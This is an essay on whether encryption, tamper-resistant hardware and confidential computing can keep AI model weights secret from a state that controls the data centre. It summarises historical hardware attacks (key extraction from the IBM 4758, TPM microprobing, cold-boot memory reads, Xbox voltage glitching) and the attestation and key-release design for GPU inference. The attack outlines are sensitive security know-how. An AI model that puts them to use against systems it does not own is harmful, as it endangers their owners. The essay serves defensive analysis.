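# Can Cryptography Protect AI Model Weights from a State That Holds the Servers?

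## What would the host state be after, and what does it control?

An AI model that serves customers abroad often runs on servers abroad. Those servers hold a copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the weights has the model. The government of the country where the servers are located (the host state) can enter the building, give orders to the company that operates it, and take the machines away. The company that owns the model (the developer) wants to do business there and still keep the weights secret from that government. It can use cryptographic tools, including encryption, keys that stay in another country, and chips that can prove to a distant owner what software they are running. But an old rule of thumb in computer security is that whoever physically holds a machine eventually gets everything out of it.

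The problem is likely to grow. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that energy shortages and slow permitting will push many new AI data centers outside the West, where they will be especially exposed.

### The weights and their worth

A language model produces text by multiplying and adding numbers, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), takes up one terabyte. Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, is about that size. It has a trillion weights, stored in 8-bit format according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2-Instruct-0905* page. Its successor has 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits each, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page, which should make 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*),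 because 4-bit formats need extra scaling numbers and developers usually keep a few parts of a model at higher precision. Either model fits on a single disk drive.

Copying a file of weights costs far less than producing it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to the report, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and computers to run it on. The architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, may be possible to infer from the weights. Running the model costs, by the report's estimate, less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). A host state that takes weights from a data center on its own soil already has the computers there.

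The host state would also get a model without its owner's restrictions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that many safeguards are built into the weights, and that a thief could remove them and pass on the modified model.

Even a friendly state may want the weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on export controls and national AI capability, distinguishes between depending on a service that foreigners operate and possessing a model that can run under national control. A state whose ministries and hospitals rely on a foreign model has an obvious reason to want the second, since the developer or the developer's government could cut off the service. The article recommends keeping lawfully obtained open weights, and the machines to run them, in case that happens. How far that satisfies a government depends on how good the open models are, and by July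 2026 they were good. In Moonshot AI's own comparison, Kimi K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by two and a half points on DeepSWE, a programming test, and by about ten on HLE-Full, a test of very hard questions. A state that takes three years to extract the weights may therefore end up with a model worse than one it could download for free.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This offers limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

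### From a terabyte to 32 bytes

Encryption uses a key, which is a random number, to scramble a file so that anyone without the key sees noise. A strong modern key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, so there are 2^256, or about 10^77, possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need around 10^59 seconds to try them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Instead of guessing, an attacker who has the encrypted weights looks for the key or for a place where the weights are unencrypted.

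Encrypting the weights means the developer has to guard a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of data. This mostly helps the developer, because the host state can copy the encrypted file as often as it likes, and the copies are useless as long as the key is somewhere else. But Grunewald and Gershovich call weights uniquely defensible because a terabyte is too much to memorize and hard to smuggle out unnoticed, and a key is too small to have this protection. Suppose a signal from a chip, such as its power consumption, leaks one bit per second. An attacker could get the whole key in under five minutes, while the weights would take about 250,000 years. RAND reports that many consider such leaks, called side channels, too slow to extract a full set of weights, but that an attacker can use them to get the key that decrypts the weights.

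(Bulk was never much protection against a host state anyway. It can carry the disks out by the front door.)

Three more tools matter here, namely hashes, public-key encryption and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, also typically 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one. The other two tools use a pair of keys, one private and one that the owner can publish. In public-key encryption, anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt. In a digital signature, the owner uses the private key to sign the hash of a file, and anyone with the public key can check that this owner signed exactly this file. Chips that prove what software they run rely on hashes and signatures, so anyone who copies such a chip's private key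 can forge its proofs.

### Stored, in transit, in use

Data can be stored on a disk, moving across a network, or in use in a computation. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft report from the US standards institute NIST, that ordinary cloud systems encrypt data in the first two states and decrypt it for the third. In *Confidential computing*, the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS) also identifies the remaining risk as access to data while a machine processes it in clear text.

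Why decrypt at all? Because encryption destroys the arithmetic. Say a weight is 3 and the model has to multiply it by 2. Encrypted, the 3 might look like 9,417. Twice that is 18,834, which decrypts to some arbitrary number and almost certainly not to 6. A model does billions of such multiplications for every token, and each needs the true value. (There are special forms of encryption that do preserve arithmetic, called homomorphic, and they are very slow.)

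The weights also stay exposed for as long as the service runs. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for any one token, but which ones it uses varies from token to token, so a server has to keep all of them ready to use. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, describes serving as work on files that stay the same across millions of requests, often on rented chips in shared data centers. The weights have to be unencrypted at least inside the chip that does the multiplying, so the main technical defense is hardware that confines the unencrypted weights to that chip and seals it.

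### What a burglar does not have

A host state can return to the servers every day for a year with the building owner's help. A skilled hacker can break into a server remotely, and a skilled burglar can get into the building, but neither has that kind of continued access. A well-documented French police operation illustrates what a host state can do.

EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging and ran its servers at the hosting company OVH in Roubaix. According to the investigators, its customers were mainly criminals. *A.L. contre la France et E.J. contre la France* (European Court of Human Rights, 2024) sets out the official facts. On 21 December 2018 a judge in Lille authorized the police to copy the data on the server, which they did in January 2019 and again that October. The copied data, most of it encrypted, went to the gendarmerie's forensic laboratory.

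*The Case of Encrochat* (Albrecht, Park and colleagues, 2024), a reconstruction by four cryptographers based largely on the French warrants, explains how the police got past the disk encryption. A few of the copied machines were unencrypted, including the servers that helped the others unlock their disks. The police also recovered a password, "theskeletonkey", with technical help from Europol. Using a standard word list, the cryptographers recovered the same password in a hundredth of a second.

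In the live phase, a series of court orders from 30 January 2020 allowed a capture device on the server. Other orders forbade OVH to interfere and required it to redirect traffic to the police. On 1 April, the police began sending spyware to the phones through EncroChat's update servers. Installing the capture device interrupted the service. Albrecht and colleagues also list an outage at the Roubaix data center at the end of March, publicly attributed to a router malfunction, but they cannot tell whether it was connected to the installation. EncroChat found the spyware in May, about sixteen months after the first copy. The capture had covered 39,571 devices by the time it stopped on 2 July.

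The exact method used to hack EncroChat is still a state secret. French prosecutors invoked "defence secrecy" to withhold it even from defendants, according to Computer Weekly's *Secrecy around EncroChat cryptophone hack breaches French constitution, court hears*. France's Constitutional Council later upheld the rule that lets them do so, according to Computer Weekly's *EncroChat* coverage.

EncroChat left the means of unlocking its disks next to the disks, which a competent developer would not do, so the case is poor evidence of how well encryption protects data. It does show what powers a state can have. France had lawful entry, a hosting company that had to cooperate and could not interfere, a laboratory, a year and a half, and the right to keep all of it secret. France sought a judge's approval each time. Other states will not, and RAND notes that they can threaten staff with prison or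 threaten their families. A small country without a good laboratory may be able to get help from other countries, since even France worked with the Dutch police and Europol.

### Three situations

What protects the weights depends a good deal on how the state uses these powers, and three cases need separate treatment.

In a *short covert visit*, an attacker has minutes or hours with a running server and must leave no trace. RAND gives the example of a criminal gang that posed as night janitors at a Japanese bank's London office and installed keystroke recorders. The attacker doesn't have to break any encryption during the visit, because a planted device can stay in place until a legitimate user unlocks the data. RAND therefore concludes that encryption alone does not stop an attacker with physical access.

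EncroChat is an example of *long compelled access*. The state forces the operator to help while the server keeps running. The developer notices nothing, or notices an outage and gets a plausible explanation. The access can last months or years.

*Open seizure* means that the state takes the machines openly. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. After a seizure, the state can keep the hardware for good and cut it open. But the developer finds out and can stop sending keys.

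Compelled access looks more dangerous to the secrecy of the weights than seizure, though seizure is more brutal. Under compelled access, the model is running, the servers already have the keys, and nobody abroad has a reason to withhold the next ones. Soldiers who seize the servers and cut the power may be left with only encrypted weights, depending on what data the chips retain without power.

### Where this attacker stands on RAND's scale

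People who discuss weight security mostly use the terms of the 2024 RAND report. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts and collected 38 ways to steal weights ("attack vectors") in nine categories, from unpatched software to military takeover. They also defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | A system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
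| SL2 | professionals who try their luck with moderate effort |
| SL3 | crime syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | the standard operations of leading state hackers, of which the top states can run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

For SL5, the report says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to withstand attack, and it judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level. The experts disagreed most about this end of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard named after RAND's top level, describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for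 years with up to $1 billion.

A host state does not fit neatly on this scale, which measures how capable an attacker is and mostly assumes that the attacker is foreign and has to sneak in. RAND warns that where intelligence services use state power on their own soil, organizations will have a "significantly harder time" than its analysis implies. For example, RAND lists military takeover as an extreme option that takes enormous resources and invites retaliation, but a host state could seize a data center with a few police officers and risk only a diplomatic dispute and some frightened investors. Bribing a technician or placing an agent on the staff is also easier at home. So a middling state that would rank around SL4 as a hacker abroad can do things in its own data centers that RAND expects only of the strongest attackers. It does not gain skill at taking chips apart, however, and states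 still differ greatly in that skill.

### The question

RAND considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not attacks that corrupt a model or shut it down. Any analysis of a server in a foreign country needs some such limit, because cryptography cannot keep a service running when the host state cuts the power, or stop the state from using the model as a customer or through one it controls. The developer's methods are also a separate matter. A later RAND report applies the five levels to algorithmic insights and finds them harder to protect than weights because they are spread more widely.

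The remaining question is whether a developer can keep its model's weights secret while running the model on servers that the host state can enter, command or seize. That means preventing the state from ever getting a usable copy, or at least delaying it until the copy is no longer worth having.

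## Does physical possession always defeat protection?

Many security engineers would expect the developer to lose. The rule they quote is the third law in Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security* (2000), that a computer to which a bad guy has "unrestricted physical access" is "not your computer anymore". Its examples of physical access are mostly crude. A thief can take out the hard drive and read it in another machine, or swap the keyboard for one with a radio transmitter and collect the owner's password.

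Johansson reexamined the law eight years later in *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1*. He wrote that critics had derided it as an excuse for not fixing any flaw that required physical access to the machine. By then ordinary computers could encrypt their whole disks, which made a stolen drive much less useful, and Johansson judged Law 3 to be "on the shakiest ground" of the three laws he examined. When he considered whether it still held, his answer was "a firm probably". The keys still have to be somewhere, and "all bets are off" once the computer is running.

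Microsoft's *June Advance Notification Service and 10 Immutable Laws Revisited* (2011) announced an updated list, and *Ten Immutable Laws Of Security (Version 2.0)* kept Law 3 word for word. Microsoft's current guidance for security architects still includes Law 3, next to a second list that starts with a rather different goal for defenders, which is to ruin the attacker's return on investment.

### The argument and its two readings

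The argument behind Law 3 is really in Law 7, which compares a key stored on the computer to a house key under the doormat. However well someone hides it, the software has to be able to find it, so a determined person can find it too. Spelled out for a server that runs a model, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The server has to use the weights without the developer present, so it must contain the decryption key or receive it.
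2. While the server uses the key, the key exists inside it as a physical state, such as charges in memory cells or voltages on wires.
3. Good enough instruments can measure any physical state. Whoever has the server in hand (the holder) can choose the instruments, replace any part that gets in the way, and try again after a failure.
4. So a holder with enough time gets the key, and with it the weights.

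The first step fails if the key is somewhere else when the holder arrives. The third fails if the measurement destroys the secret, or if the machine erases it after a few failed attempts. Law 7's reasoning about software is also incomplete, because many computers now have a security chip that uses a key on the software's behalf without releasing it, so the holder has to get into the chip. "Enough time" is also unspecified and could range from an afternoon to a century.

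The maxim has a strong reading, that every device will eventually be broken whatever its designers do, and a weak one, that every device can be broken with enough money, time and skill. No track record can refute the strong reading, because a device that has resisted attack for ten years may be broken in the eleventh. The weak reading is more useful to a developer, who only needs an attack to cost more than a copy of the weights is worth, or to take so long that the copy is no longer valuable. People who build protected hardware tend to think this way. Weingart, at IBM, set out to match protection methods to attacks by complexity and cost.

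What have the prices been?

### Sound armor, faulty commands

The IBM 4758 was a security module, a small armored computer that banks used to guard keys, including those from which they calculate customers' PINs. According to Anderson's *Security Engineering*, it was the first commercial product evaluated to the highest level of tamper resistance then set by the US government. Anderson explained in a talk that opening the lid of an ordinary module cuts the power to the memory, which erases the keys. IBM went further with the 4758, casting the processor, battery and other components into a core with sensors around it.

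In 2001, Cambridge researchers Mike Bond and Richard Clayton extracted the keys from an IBM 4758 cryptographic coprocessor without breaching its protective casing. According to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, they needed only about 20 minutes with the device, one employee's permission to enter part of a key, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing.

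The attack worked because the module accepted commands that were each harmless on their own. It would export a secret key only if the key was encrypted under an export key that nobody was supposed to know, so the researchers needed an export key whose value they knew. The cipher, DES, had 56-bit keys. Clayton and Bond, in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, calculated that their board would need 69 years to try them all at 33 million guesses per second. But they could have the module make 16,384 keys that differed from one another in known ways and encrypt the same value under each. Finding any one of these keys revealed all the others, and took about 37 hours on average.

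That gave them only single DES keys, but the module protected its valuable keys with triple DES, which here combined two different DES keys. A second flaw let users create double-length keys with two identical halves, which are only as strong as single DES, and then swap halves between two such keys. The module accepted the result as a proper export key.

IBM stopped the attack with a software change in February 2002. Adida, Bond and colleagues (2005) then showed in *A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA* that two newly added commands again exposed secret keys and PINs. The University of Cambridge page states that no known physical attack would reach the keys, and Anderson describes IBM's later flagship as not hugely changed apart from fixes to some of the bugs his group found. The 4758 is therefore the best counterexample to the strong reading, because its hardware protection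 held even though its software twice exposed the keys.

Anderson describes an older weakness that matters more when the attacker is the host state. In the 1980s, a maintenance engineer who came to change a module's battery could disable the tamper sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. A state that commands the data center's staff can arrange as many maintenance visits as it needs.

### Six months with a microscope

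Christopher Tarnovsky broke through the physical protection of an Infineon Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a type of chip that stores encryption keys inside ordinary computers. *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked* (Robertson, 2010) cites an estimate that as many as 100 million PCs and servers had such chips.

Tarnovsky dissolved the chip's outer layers and used fine needles to tap the lines that carried its instructions. Help Net Security's *Researcher hacks security encryption chip found on millions of PCs* explains that these instructions traveled unencrypted inside the chip, although he still had to avoid traps in its software. The project took six months and a type of microscope that sells for about $70,000, according to LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference*. Dark Reading's *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*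 reports that the microscope can be rented for $350 an hour, and that he used up many chips and needles. He said Infineon first told him that what he had done was impossible.

The standards body behind the TPM replied that the attack was "exceedingly difficult to replicate in a real-world environment". That is true for a laptop thief, but it is less reassuring against a government, which can buy a microscope and hire someone like Tarnovsky. Tarnovsky expected the method to work on every Infineon chip of the same design, according to CBS News, so a laboratory could practice on store-bought chips before attacking the target chip.

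Smartcards, simpler relatives of these chips, had an even worse record. In the 1990s, Anderson and Kuhn reported in *Tamper Resistance* that attackers routinely broke them. The two researchers also found weaknesses in a chip that a government signals agency had called "the most secure processor generally available".

### Memory that fades slowly

In 2008, J. Alex Halderman and colleagues showed that a holder may not need to open a chip. A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away unless it is constantly refreshed. Halderman's group found that the data took seconds to fade at room temperature after the power was cut, and much longer in the cold, though most people had assumed it vanished at once. When they cooled the memory to around −50 °C with an upturned can of air duster, less than one percent of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power.

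That leaves enough time to restart the machine with a small program that copies the memory, or to move the memory to another computer. An attacker can find the key in the copy because encryption software expands it into a longer table, which it keeps in memory for speed. The table has a recognizable structure and enough redundancy to correct the bits that decayed. The group defeated the disk encryption built into Windows, macOS and Linux. One Windows configuration, in which the TPM released the disk key automatically at startup, failed even if the computer was off, because a thief could switch it on and then read the memory.

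None of this broke the encryption or the TPM. The keys were in memory because the computer was using them, as Johansson had warned. Soldiers who seize a running server would be in the same position as Halderman's group, with better equipment. (Server processors can now encrypt what they write to memory, which defeats the spray can but leaves other attacks.)

### Consoles, or the attacker as customer

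Game consoles offer the longest record, since their makers sell them to the people they want to keep out. Console makers want their machines to run only paid-for games, while many buyers want to play games without paying. On the first Xbox, a secret piece of startup code travelled unencrypted to the processor over a fast connection, where simple custom hardware could record it. In the 2019 talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019), one of the Microsoft engineers responsible for Xbox security, said that every console before the Xbox One had been modified to allow piracy. The Xbox One had by then been on sale for almost six years without its security being broken.

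So the company that wrote Law 3 had built a machine to withstand unrestricted physical access. Its engineers trusted only the main processor chip. They assumed that the attacker could watch and alter everything outside it, including the disk and the memory, and they made each startup stage's keys available only during that stage. They also set a budget. Per 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attack had to cost more than ten games, or about $600. Attacks on the silicon with a chip laboratory's tools were outside the plan, and in the same talk Chen described a group that had bought several Xboxes, scraped a chip away layer by layer and worked out where to drill. (3mdeb does not mention which model.)

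Layering limited the damage from any ordinary bug. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains that keys changed between versions of the system, so an attacker who broke one version could not decrypt the next. Only the boot ROM lacked this protection. It is the first code the chip runs and is fixed in the silicon at manufacture. Microsoft kept it to roughly 19 kilobytes of instructions.

In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's protection. His method, voltage glitching, briefly collapses the processor's supply voltage so that it skips or garbles an instruction. One glitch skipped the step that switches on memory protection. Another corrupted a copying operation so that the processor jumped into data the attacker had supplied. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the success rate of each at about one percent, so both work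 together about once in 10,000 tries, which would take under three hours at one restart per second. Finding the right timing was harder, taking up to millions of restarts. An attacker who succeeds controls the machine before it checks any signature and can decrypt every later stage. Microsoft cannot patch the chips it has already sold, but the attack affects only early versions of the console.

Microsoft's console may have lasted about twelve years partly because few people were interested in breaking it. Kotaku relays a suggestion that Microsoft removed the main motive in 2016, when it began letting owners run their own software in an official developer mode. Newer consoles have held up less well. In September 2026 hackers released a PlayStation 5 jailbreak that covers nearly all versions of the system software, according to the title of TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every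 firmware version* (2026). Posts described in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles, Xbox Says the One to Mod* (Barr, 2026) suggest that players were soon using it for piracy on a large scale. In October, about sixteen months after the Nintendo Switch 2 went on sale, someone reportedly jailbroke it with help from OpenAI's Codex, a programming agent (Mirchandani, 2026, *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*). If AI systems can do more of the reverse engineering, an attack now costs less than prices from the 2010s suggest.

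Some of this is due to design and implementation errors rather than possession. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor object in *SoK* that research on circuit-board tampering often cites console modchips (small chips that owners solder in to get past the checks) but rarely discusses implementation errors and security architecture. For example, leaving the first Xbox's startup code unencrypted was a design mistake that Microsoft did not repeat.

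### Phones in the evidence room

Police trying to unlock a phone resemble a host state more closely than console owners do, because they have legal authority, a laboratory, money and time. In 2016, after Apple refused to help, the FBI paid an outside firm to get into the iPhone 5C of one of the San Bernardino attackers. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said the FBI had paid $900,000.

An iPhone combines the owner's passcode with a secret fused into the processor, so every guess has to run on the phone itself, and copying the encrypted storage to a faster computer doesn't help. Each guess takes about 80 milliseconds, so trying all million six-digit codes would take 22 hours. To prevent this, newer iPhones have a separate security processor that imposes growing delays after wrong guesses, and the owner can set the phone to erase its keys after ten wrong guesses. Extraction tools rely on flaws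 that bypass the limit on guesses, or on phones that have been unlocked at least once since they were switched on, because many of the keys are then already in memory.

The advantage shifts between phone makers and the companies that make extraction tools. Documents leaked in 2024 from Cellebrite, a leading maker of these tools, showed that in April of that year it could not yet unlock most iPhones running the newest system software, though it could unlock many older combinations of phone and software. Later that year, Apple made iPhones restart automatically after three days without being unlocked, which clears decryption keys from memory. In early 2026, a few weeks after seizing a Washington Post reporter's iPhone, the FBI told a court that it had been unable to extract the data. The phone was in Lockdown Mode, which turns off many features to give attackers fewer openings. But a phone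 held as evidence stays on its old software while the tools improve, so a failed extraction in the first month is weak evidence that extraction will still fail in the third year.

### What a rack of accelerators shares with the survivors

The devices that held out longest were the 4758's armor, the Xbox One and a recently restarted iPhone. They hold a small secret and expose little to attackers, and several of them erase the secret when something goes wrong. Their contents are also not worth very much to most attackers.

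An AI data center consists of racks of accelerators, the chips that do a model's multiplications. The key that unlocks the weights is 32 bytes, as small as any of the secrets above. But while the 4758 could do all its work with the keys inside its sealed core, an accelerator serving a model has to read the weights themselves over and over, and they take up a terabyte or more across many memory chips. Erasing the key protects the weights on disk but not those already in memory.

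An AI server also has a much larger attack surface. Its processors, accelerators and network cards each have their own startup code, and it runs an operating system, drivers and serving software that the developer keeps updating. Microsoft had only 19 kilobytes of boot code to review line by line and still missed what two glitches would do to it. IBM exposed the keys in a module with a far smaller job by adding two commands.

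Ordinary servers have no equivalent of the 4758's erasing core, although engineers could build one. An iPhone is also unused most of the time, so restarting it every three days doesn't inconvenience its owner. A server that answers customers around the clock must always have its keys available, so it is almost always in the state in which police hope to find a phone.

The comparison is worst for the developer on the value of the secret. Microsoft wanted attacks on the Xbox One to cost more than $600, and RAND's figure for training GPT-4, $78 million, is 130,000 times that. A state could easily afford Tarnovsky's microscope or even the FBI's $900,000. Pirates also need an attack that thousands of people can repeat at home, and much of the manufacturers' reassurance after each break was that most people couldn't. A host state can ruin a hundred accelerators trying, because every copy of the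 weights is the same and it needs to succeed only once, on one server.

It helps the developer that weights lose much of their value within a few years, as free models catch up. Console makers, by contrast, lose if a break comes at any time while they still sell games, and banks kept using the same kind of module for decades. Free models may also take away much of a host state's reason to attack, as developer mode apparently did for Xbox owners. A chip that kept its secrets for half as long as the Xbox One did would be good enough, if it could do so against a government that wanted them from the first day.

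## How can a model run on a server its owner does not trust?

Chipmakers now sell server processors for confidential computing, which follows the Xbox One's principle of trusting only the main chip. Part of the processor's work happens in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates and encrypts so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The processor can also sign a statement about the software inside the TEE, which someone in another country can check before sending that software a secret, a process called remote attestation. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a reference design for serving a model this way.

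### A virtual machine its operator cannot read

A program called a hypervisor divides a cloud server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Anyone who controls the hypervisor, including a state that gives the operator orders, can normally use it to read and change everything in a virtual machine's memory.

A confidential virtual machine is a virtual computer that runs inside a TEE. AMD sells its version as SEV-SNP and Intel sells its version as TDX. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe AMD's version in *AMD SEV-SNP*. A small security processor on the chip starts before the main cores and generates a random key for each virtual machine. It loads the key directly into the circuits that connect the chip to its memory modules. Those circuits encrypt data going to memory and decrypt data coming back, so the data is readable only inside the chip. When the hypervisor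 pauses the virtual machine, the hardware also encrypts the values that the cores were working on.

Even when memory is encrypted, the hypervisor still controls where each page of data goes in physical memory, so it could swap two encrypted pages or restore an old one without being able to read them. AMD's processors therefore keep a table of which virtual machine owns which page and check it on relevant accesses. This stops hostile software, but it does not address a device attached to the memory's wiring.

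### How a chip proves what it is running

The proof starts with measured boot, in which the hardware takes a hash of the software as it loads. AMD's security processor builds up one hash page by page. If D is the running value and H the hash function (SHA-384), then for the *n*th page

D*ₙ* = H(D*ₙ*₋₁, H(page*ₙ*), address*ₙ*, type*ₙ*, permissions*ₙ*)

Each value depends on the one before, so changing a single byte, or loading the same pages in another order, changes the final value, which is called the measurement. The measurement typically covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, its first files, its startup options and the processor's initial state. It doesn't cover anything the machine loads later from a disk or the network, so the measured software has to check that itself.

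The chip then signs the measurement, relying on its root of trust, which is a secret and some code that the manufacturer builds into the silicon. An AMD processor calculates its private signing key, called the attestation key, from its fused secret and its firmware version numbers. A firmware update therefore changes the key, and someone who has stolen the key for one version can't work out the key for another without the fused secret.

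A chain of certificates connects this key to the chipmaker. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, the intermediate key signs a certificate for the individual chip's key, and the chip's key signs the attestation report. Someone checking the report needs only AMD's root public key in advance. They should store a copy rather than download it each time, because an attacker on the network could replace the downloaded key.

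The report is about a kilobyte long. Besides the measurement, it lists firmware versions and security settings, such as whether debugging is on, and has 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill as it likes. To receive secrets, the virtual machine generates a fresh pair of keys and fills these bytes with a hash of the public key combined with a random number from the other side. The random number shows that the report is new, and the hash ties the public key to the measured software.

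None of this shows that the software is trustworthy. Asad and colleagues point out that a backdoored image also gets an accurate measurement. The developer has to know in advance which measurement to expect. That requires a build process that produces exactly the same bytes every time, because even a different timestamp in a compiled file changes the measurement.

### Extending the boundary to the GPUs

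So far this protects the main processor, the CPU, but a large model runs mostly on accelerators, typically NVIDIA's GPUs. The weights reach these separate devices over a connection called PCIe, where someone with access to the server could intercept them. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its H100 generation but documents little of how it works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed its inner workings from patents, open driver code and intercepted traffic.

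At startup, NVIDIA's driver inside the confidential virtual machine and a security processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. To send data to the GPU, software in the virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in a staging buffer, ordinary memory that both sides can access. The GPU fetches the data, decrypts it and stores it in a protected region of its own memory. A counter changes with every transfer, so replaying an old message fails.

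A firewall on the GPU blocks the host from the protected memory region and most of the control registers. Gu and colleagues read all of the roughly 4.2 million addresses in the register space, and 99.78 percent returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, most of which have no public explanation. The researchers also found unencrypted message headers and completion signals, which reveal some of the GPU's activity to an observer and in places allow some interference. They did not extract any weights, but the NVIDIA software that moves the weights is closed-source, and they call their account of that step speculation.

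A big model also needs several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over a faster connection called NVLink. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted on the H100 for speed. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts it.

Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the GPU's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes them as encrypted there, and *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) also refers to encrypted GPU memory. Gu and colleagues write that data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory for the GPU to work on it. Their account is more credible, at least for the H100, because they examined the mechanism, while Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the security. If Gu and colleagues are right, the firewall and the packaging protect the weights in memory. The memory is in the same sealed package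 as the processor, and anyone who opens it to attach probes risks destroying the chip.

The GPU has its own fused key and a certificate chain that ends at NVIDIA, but the security of the weights still depends on the CPU's virtual machine. The virtual machine has the weights before the GPU does, its driver negotiates the session keys, and it has the privileges to configure the GPU. In the setup that Gu and colleagues studied, it also runs the program that checks the GPU's certificates. Anyone who controls that virtual machine, or can convincingly impersonate it, gets the weights however well the GPU protects its own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the accelerator obtains the key itself and the CPU only passes along encrypted data. The developer would then no longer have to trust the CPU, but NVIDIA's current mode requires a confidential virtual machine.

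### From the developer's office to a foreign rack

Suppose a developer wants to run a one-terabyte model in the host state, on a server with eight B200s, which are Blackwell GPUs. Under Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts ("wraps") the data key with a second key that stays in a key server. The developer can replace the second key without encrypting the terabyte again. At this stage the developer has to trust its own premises, where an unencrypted copy probably still exists, and the computers on which it builds the loader, the program that will decrypt and run the weights abroad.

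The developer can move the encrypted weights and keep them on any storage, including the host state's. Their secrecy then depends on the cipher and on the developer using it properly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that files this large can exceed what a cipher can safely encrypt under one key. The widely used AES-GCM can encrypt only about 69 gigabytes in a single message, so the developer has to split the weights up. The keys must also stay secret for as long as the weights matter, because the state can keep its copy and decrypt it if the keys ever leak.

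Next, the operator starts a confidential virtual machine with the loader inside. The operator can read the loader without doing harm, because it contains no secrets, but changing it also changes the measurement. The developer has to trust the processor to measure correctly, and therefore the company that designed it and the factory that made it.

The loader generates a one-time key pair and opens an encrypted connection to the key server over a network the operator controls. The CPU signs a report that includes a hash of the one-time public key, and the GPUs supply their own reports. At this step, the developer must trust that the chipmakers have kept their signing keys safe and that nobody has copied an attestation key out of a chip.

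The key server releases a key only if every check passes. The signatures must lead back to the chipmakers' root keys, with no revoked certificates. The firmware must be recent enough, debugging must be off, and the random number must match. The measurement must be on the developer's list of approved loaders. The developer has to trust its own checking code and keep that list current. If the list still includes an old loader with a known flaw, the state can start that version, pass every check and then use the flaw to get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave".

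A developer facing a host state could also check the individual chip. AMD's ordinary reports identify the processor, so the key server could reject reports from any processor the developer did not install itself. AMD also lets cloud companies use a kind of key that conceals which chip signed, so the key server would have to reject reports signed with those keys.

If everything matches, the key server unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the one-time public key and sends it, a step called key release. The operator carries the message but can't open it, provided the private half of the one-time key is inside the virtual machine. The developer's evidence for that is the chip's signature.

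Finally, the loader decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU for this encrypted transfer in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without confidential mode. If all eight GPUs load their share at once, a terabyte takes 13 to 36 seconds instead of about 2.5. The model then stays in GPU memory and answers requests. From here on, the developer has to trust all the code in the virtual machine, including code it didn't write, such as the operating system and libraries like PyTorch. Some of that code processes customers' inputs, so the host state can send inputs to it by becoming a customer.

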